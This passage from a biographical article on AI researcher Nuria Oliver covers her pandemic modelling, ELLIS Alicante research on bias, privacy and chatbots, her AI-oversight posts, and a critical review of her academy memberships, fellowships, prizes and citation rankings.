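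The survey is more useful for comparisons. If the same sort of people answer each week, a sudden rise in reported symptoms or loneliness probably reflects a real change, even if the estimated level is wrong. A very large sample also lets researchers examine small groups that an ordinary poll would barely reach. Oliver and her colleagues later published population studies of why some people were unwilling to stay confined (2021) and of social isolation (2022). Such studies depend more on how the answers relate to one another than on exact national totals, though self-selection can distort those relationships too.

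### The XPRIZE contest

Oliver also co-led ValenciaIA4COVID, the team that won the $500,000 XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, sponsored by the technology company Cognizant. Teams had to build a program that forecast infections in many countries and regions from past cases and the restrictions in force, such as school closures or limits on gatherings. They also had to build a second program that recommended which restrictions to adopt.

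The second program needs the first. It takes a possible set of restrictions, asks the forecaster how many infections would follow, and compares the answer with what the restrictions would cost. Take three invented plans:

| Plan | Cost | Forecast infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1,000 |
| B | 4 | 1,200 |
| C | 6 | 1,500 |

Plan C can be ruled out, because B is cheaper and leads to fewer infections. Choosing between A and B is harder, because A prevents 200 more infections but costs twice as much, and whether that is worth it can't be calculated. Economists call the plans left after such a comparison Pareto-optimal. The Valencian team's recommender searched for such plans and left the final choice to politicians.

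In late December 2020, ELLIS Alicante's *News* reported that the team's forecaster was so far the most accurate for Europe and Asia. This was a harder test than Oliver's earlier models had faced, because the organisers compared the forecasts with infections that occurred after the teams submitted their programs. Nobody could check the recommender this way, because when a region closes its schools, nobody can observe how many infections it would have had with them open. The value of each recommendation therefore depends on how well the forecaster predicts infections under policies the region didn't try.

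The team described its models in *Open Data Science to fight COVID-19* (2021), which won a best-paper award at a European machine-learning conference. Five of its nine authors, including Oliver, later worked on a forecasting model that also accounted for vaccinations.

### Research at ELLIS Alicante

The foundation divides its research into three areas. The first, AI that understands people, continues the work on computational models of human behaviour that Oliver began at MIT. The second covers chatbots and other systems that interact with people, and the third deals with discrimination, loss of privacy and other reasons not to trust AI. The foundation reported 29 scientific publications in 2025, and its first four doctoral students defended their theses that year.

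One of the four, Aditya Gulati, studied the attractiveness halo effect, people's tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues, and whether AI systems show it too. In experiments with 12,000 artificial faces, he found that programs that generate images from text tend to associate attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness. He also found that programs that classify faces by gender made more errors on less attractive faces, particularly those of non-white women.

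The second result suggests a practical harm, since a person whose face such a program misclassifies could have trouble with an automated identity check. But the faces were artificial, so an "error" presumably means that the classifier's result differed from the gender the image generator was supposed to depict. The generator may have caused some of these errors, and photographs of real people would be a better test. Gulati, Oliver, Miriam Doh and Canali presented a paper on this kind of bias, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, at the fairness conference FAccT in June 2026.

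Mengting Wei, a visiting doctoral student, took a different approach to the same problem. She checked faces from eight image generators, four American and four Chinese, for bias by gender, age, race and attractiveness. The faces showed five emotions and a neutral expression. Comparing models from two countries helps show whether a bias comes from one country's developers and data or is more general. The resulting preprint, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), is about how the requested emotion affects what sort of person the generator depicts.

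The research on privacy follows on from Oliver's work with phone companies. Gergely Németh's thesis was about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each one trains a copy on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. The OPAL project similarly aimed to keep records in place by sending programs to the phone companies' servers. This doesn't fully protect the records in federated learning either, because an attacker may be able to work out from the model whether a particular person's data was used to train it. Németh, Oliver and their co-authors studied how the size of the models affects both this risk and the models' accuracy.

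Other projects concern people who confide in chatbots or learn from them. *Between Help and Harm*, published in *JMIR Mental Health* in March 2026, evaluates how language models handle mental health crises. A chatbot may recognise that someone is in danger and still give a poor reply, so its performance is harder to score than a task with one correct label. In education, Lucile Favero is developing Maike, a chatbot meant to make students think by asking them questions. The plan is to compare it with ordinary teaching and with standard chatbots on reasoning, memory and engagement. In 2025, Favero's team won an international competition for programs that generate critical questions about an argument. That ability is useful in a tutor like Maike, but the win doesn't yet show that students learn more from it.

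### Public and advisory posts

Oliver's public posts since the pandemic have mostly concerned the oversight of AI. Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* of Oliver, from 2025, lists four of them, shown here with her two ELLIS posts:

| Post | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Director of ELLIS Alicante | Current |
| Vice-president of ELLIS | Current, on a board elected in 2025 for two years |
| Only independent board member of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency | Held in 2025; no later confirmation |
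| Chair of the social council of UNED, Spain's national distance university | Held in 2025; no later confirmation |
| Spain's representative on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | Held in 2025; no later confirmation |
| Chair for transparency in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Ended when the drafters finished the Code in 2025 |

ELLIS Alicante's biography of Oliver, which lists publications up to October 2026, omits the AESIA, UNED and Safety Report posts. This is weak evidence that she has given them up, because the biography is short and mentions only that she advises "numerous institutions". CIFAR calls her UNED post president of the board of trustees, which is most likely another translation of the same title.

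The AESIA seat is probably the one closest to enforcement, since the agency supervises how companies and public bodies in Spain use AI. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and leaves policy to governments.

The Code of Practice helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. As chair for transparency, Oliver led the drafting of the rules on what developers should record about a model and what they should tell regulators and the businesses that build on it. The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the required information. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must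 show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Oliver has also been deputy chair of the international committee that advises CIFAR on Canada's AI strategy, a trustee of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and a board member of the Spanish bank Bankia. The European Central Bank appointed her to a group that proposed themes for the new euro banknotes.

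## Academy memberships, fellowships and awards

Oliver received most of her honours after 2015. Academia Europaea lists only two between her doctorate in 2000 and the end of 2015, then six for 2016 alone. Lifetime membership of an academy and a conference's best-paper award recognise quite different things, so the honours are easier to assess by type than by date.

### Academies

Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering has at most 60 full members. It advertises vacant seats in the official gazette (BOE), members propose candidates, and the academy votes in a plenary session. BOE's *Resolución de 23 de junio de 2025* (2025), a recent notice for three seats, allowed two months for proposals.

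The Real Academia de Ingeniería elected Oliver on 22 May 2018 after four members proposed her, according to its annual report, *Memoria de actividades. Curso académico 2018-2019*. New members take their seats at a ceremony where they give an inaugural speech, and Oliver gave hers on 11 December 2018. In it she contrasted AI systems that follow rules of logic with systems that learn from data, the approach she had used since MIT. She has therefore been a full member since that day, although ELLIS Alicante's biography still calls her "académica electa", a title for someone who has not yet taken the seat. The Real Academia Nacional de Medicina de España (2023) used the correct title, "Académica de Número", in an invitation to one of her lectures.

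Three women joined the academy between 2003 and 2006. The next 11 new members were men, followed by Oliver. In an elDiario.es interview two days before the ceremony, *Nuria Oliver desea contribuir a una Academia que inspire a futuras ingenieras* (2018), she said that her appointment reflected a plan to rejuvenate the academy and make it more visible. The members may therefore have considered more than her research when choosing her. She also hoped that many more women would follow, but the next four new members, up to September 2019, were men.

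Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy covering the sciences and humanities, elected Oliver in the same year. Its members nominate candidates, and specialists in the candidate's field review them. Oliver also belongs to the CHI Academy, which honours people who have shaped the field of human-computer interaction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, awards this title through its special interest group on the field. She is also a corresponding member of the Mexican Academy of Engineering, a form of membership that academies usually offer to people abroad.

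### Fellowships

The European Association for Artificial Intelligence made Oliver a Fellow in 2016, and the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) did the same in 2017. Scientific societies give this grade of membership to a small share of their members for their achievements. The ACM reserves it for about 1% of its members, and the IEEE can promote at most one in a thousand of its voting members each year. Both societies rely on nominations and references from people who know the candidate's work.

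The ACM recognised Oliver for her contributions to "probabilistic multimodal models of human behavior" and their uses in intelligent, interactive systems. Multimodal systems combine several kinds of input, as SEER did with sound, video and keyboard use. The IEEE cited nearly the same work, on probabilistic models of human behaviour and the design of interactive intelligent systems. Both citations best fit her research at MIT and Microsoft. Neither society mentioned data for social good, although she had worked on it for years by then. Older work has an advantage in such decisions because referees can see what other researchers have done with it.

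Oliver is also a Fellow of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association and of ELLIS. The ELLIS fellowship is weaker evidence of outside recognition, since she co-founded the network and is its vice-president.

### Prizes for particular papers

In 2014, the ACM's conference on multimodal interaction gave the 2002 paper on SEER its ten-year technical impact award, which recognises influence on later research.

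Best-paper awards are given before anyone knows whether other researchers will use the work. Oliver shared one with her co-authors at the RecSys conference in 2012, for a paper on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. She shared two more at Ubicomp, a leading conference on computing in everyday surroundings, in 2014 for the research in Trento on what people thought their phone data were worth, and in 2015 for the boredom study.

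These prizes appear in Universidad Miguel Hernández's *Laudatio Honoris Causa Nuria Oliver* (2018), the speech praising her when the university gave her an honorary doctorate. The speech also mentions a distinction from the Pattern Recognition Society for her paper on LAFTER, the face tracker from her thesis. Two 2009 papers, presented at the ACM Multimedia and MobileHCI conferences, sometimes appear in lists of her best-paper awards, but the speech lists them only as nominations.

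### Prizes for a career

MIT Technology Review named Oliver, then 33 and at Microsoft, to the 2004 TR100, its list of 100 innovators under 35. The magazine credited her with more intuitive ways for people to interact with computers, such as the smart office and a system that responds to hand gestures. Oliver told the magazine that she wanted to "endow computers with a perception and understanding of what is happening". A computer could then, for instance, detect that its user was busy and hold back messages. Serge Belongie, now president of ELLIS, was on the same list.

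Her main prizes since then are:

| Year | Prize | Awarded by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | National Computing Award, Ángela Ruiz Robles category | Spain's scientific society for computing |
| 2017 | Medal for business and social impact | Valencian government |
| 2018 | Engineer of the Year | Spain's professional association of telecommunication engineers |
| 2021 | Rey Jaime I Award for New Technologies | Rey Jaime I Awards Foundation, Valencia |
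| 2021 | Abie Award for technology leadership | AnitaB.org, a US non-profit for women in technology |
| 2023 or 2024 | Hypatia European Science Prize | Barcelona City Council, with Academia Europaea's Barcelona branch |
| 2025 | Talgo prize for excellence in engineering | Talgo, a Spanish train manufacturer |
| 2025 | National Research Award | Spain's science ministry |

ELLIS Alicante dates the Valencian medal to 2018, but Academia Europaea and the honorary doctorate speech both give 2017. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because Federico Botella, the computer scientist who had proposed Oliver for the doctorate, gave the speech on 4 October 2018, before that year's ceremony. The Valencian government presents its yearly distinctions on 9 October, the region's public holiday.

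Sources differ on the date of the Hypatia Prize. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *AI expert Nuria Oliver wins the Hypatia Prize* reported on 4 March 2024 that the mayor had presented it, while ELLIS Alicante dates it to 2023. The organisers probably counted it as the 2023 edition and held the ceremony the following spring. The prize was worth €30,000 and recognised Oliver's research on new AI methods and systems that benefit society, which is closer to her foundation's stated purpose than the ACM and IEEE citations are. However, one of the two organisers is an academy to which she already belonged.

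Spain's royal household calls the National Research Awards the country's most important recognition for scientific research. They go to Spanish researchers with long careers and international standing, and in 2025 there was only one winner for mathematics, computing and communications combined. The ministry granted Oliver that award, worth €30,000, in October 2025, and King Felipe VI presented it in Barcelona on 4 May 2026.

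The official order, BOE's *Orden CNU/1286/2025, de 28 de octubre* (2025), gives the jury's reasons. The jury credited her with innovative contributions to AI, especially in modelling human behaviour and in the interaction between people and machines. It also cited the use of her research in telecommunications, health and financial services, and her "significant number" of patents. ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver receives the 2025 National Research Award in Mathematics and Information* (2026) adds that the award recognises her leadership of research for the common good, but the jury's published reasons mention neither this nor ELLIS. The jury rewarded much the same work as the ACM and the IEEE did, with more emphasis on its practical use.

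Botella's speech gives some examples of the practical use of Oliver's work. Nokia licensed LAFTER in 1997, and Oliver's group passed its SmartCar research to Volvo, the project's main sponsor. At Telefónica, she and her team developed MoviPill, a phone game that encourages older people to take their medicines, and presented it at the headquarters of the drug company Novartis. The licence is the strongest of these examples because a company obtained rights to the software, while a presentation shows interest at most. Her most cited patent, which covers the control of a computer by hand gestures, had 722 citations by September 2018, but citations don't show that anyone sold a product based on it.

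The university approved the honorary doctorate in July 2017 and conferred it in October 2018, partly because of her work as a speaker. Botella said he had become a "fan" after watching an online talk she gave to 200 girls and young women in April 2016. He praised both her research and her efforts to draw girls into technology.

### "First woman" claims

Botella called Oliver the first Spanish woman researcher on the TR100 list and the first Spanish woman to be named a Rising Talent of the Women's Forum for the Economy and Society, in 2009. The ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, calls her the first female computer scientist in Spain to become an ACM Distinguished Scientist and the first to become an ACM Fellow. She became a Distinguished Scientist, the grade below Fellow, in 2015. The foundation also describes her as the fourth and youngest female member of the Royal Academy of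 Engineering.

The academy's list of members confirms that she was the fourth woman. It doesn't give ages, but "youngest" was almost certainly true when she joined. Oliver was 33 in 2004, and the other three women had all joined by March 2006. If any of them were younger than Oliver, she would have joined by about the age of 35, which would be remarkable because the academy elects people for long careers. Either description could go out of date as more women join.

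The other claims are plausible, but they come from a host institution and a speech of praise, and the awarding organisations don't seem to have made them. They are also narrower than they sound. The TR100 was only five years old in 2004, so few Spanish women had had a chance to appear on it. The Rising Talents are all women, so the first Spanish woman among them was also the first Spaniard. The ISI Foundation's wording, "in Spain", leaves out Spanish women who work abroad.

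The ACM began naming Fellows in the early 1990s, so if Oliver was the first woman working in Spain to be chosen, it took the society more than 20 years to choose one. Oliver told elDiario.es that few girls choose computing partly because women's work goes unrecognised, which leaves girls without role models. She also blamed stereotypes, a bias that leads both men and women to undervalue women, and the sexist culture of some technology companies. On this view, the first award to a woman matters mainly because it gives later women a role model. The 2025 National Research Awards were more balanced than the academy, with women making up six of the ten senior winners.

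### Citation rankings

By September 2018, Oliver had published more than 180 papers, which other researchers had cited over 14,800 times, according to Botella. Her most cited paper, a 2000 journal article on modelling human interactions, accounted for more than 1,800 of those citations, about an eighth. Citation totals depend heavily on a few successful papers and on how long ago they came out.

ELLIS Alicante cites two rankings meant to correct for this. Research.com has placed Oliver first among Spain's women computer scientists for scientific impact each year from 2022 to 2026. It ranks people by the D-index, a version of the h-index limited to one discipline. A researcher's D-index is the largest number N for which N of their papers in the field have at least N citations each. Someone whose four papers have 1,800, 90, 5 and 2 citations has an index of 3, and it would still be 3 if the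 first paper had only 10 citations. The measure therefore favours a long series of well-cited papers over one famous result. It also gives every co-author full credit, which helps people who have led large teams, as Oliver did at Telefónica.

The second ranking is the "top 2%" list, which has included Oliver since 2020. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues compile it using Scopus, a commercial database of publications. They combine six citation measures, three of which count only papers where the scientist was the sole author or had a prominent place in the author list. Oliver was first author of the 2002 paper on SEER, so it counts towards two of those three. The London crime study counts towards none, because she was neither first nor last author. The list has about 200,000 names from all fields of science, so a place on it is much less exclusive than an ACM or IEEE fellowship.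 Ioannidis's team publishes separate versions for whole careers and for single years, and a researcher can appear on one without the other.
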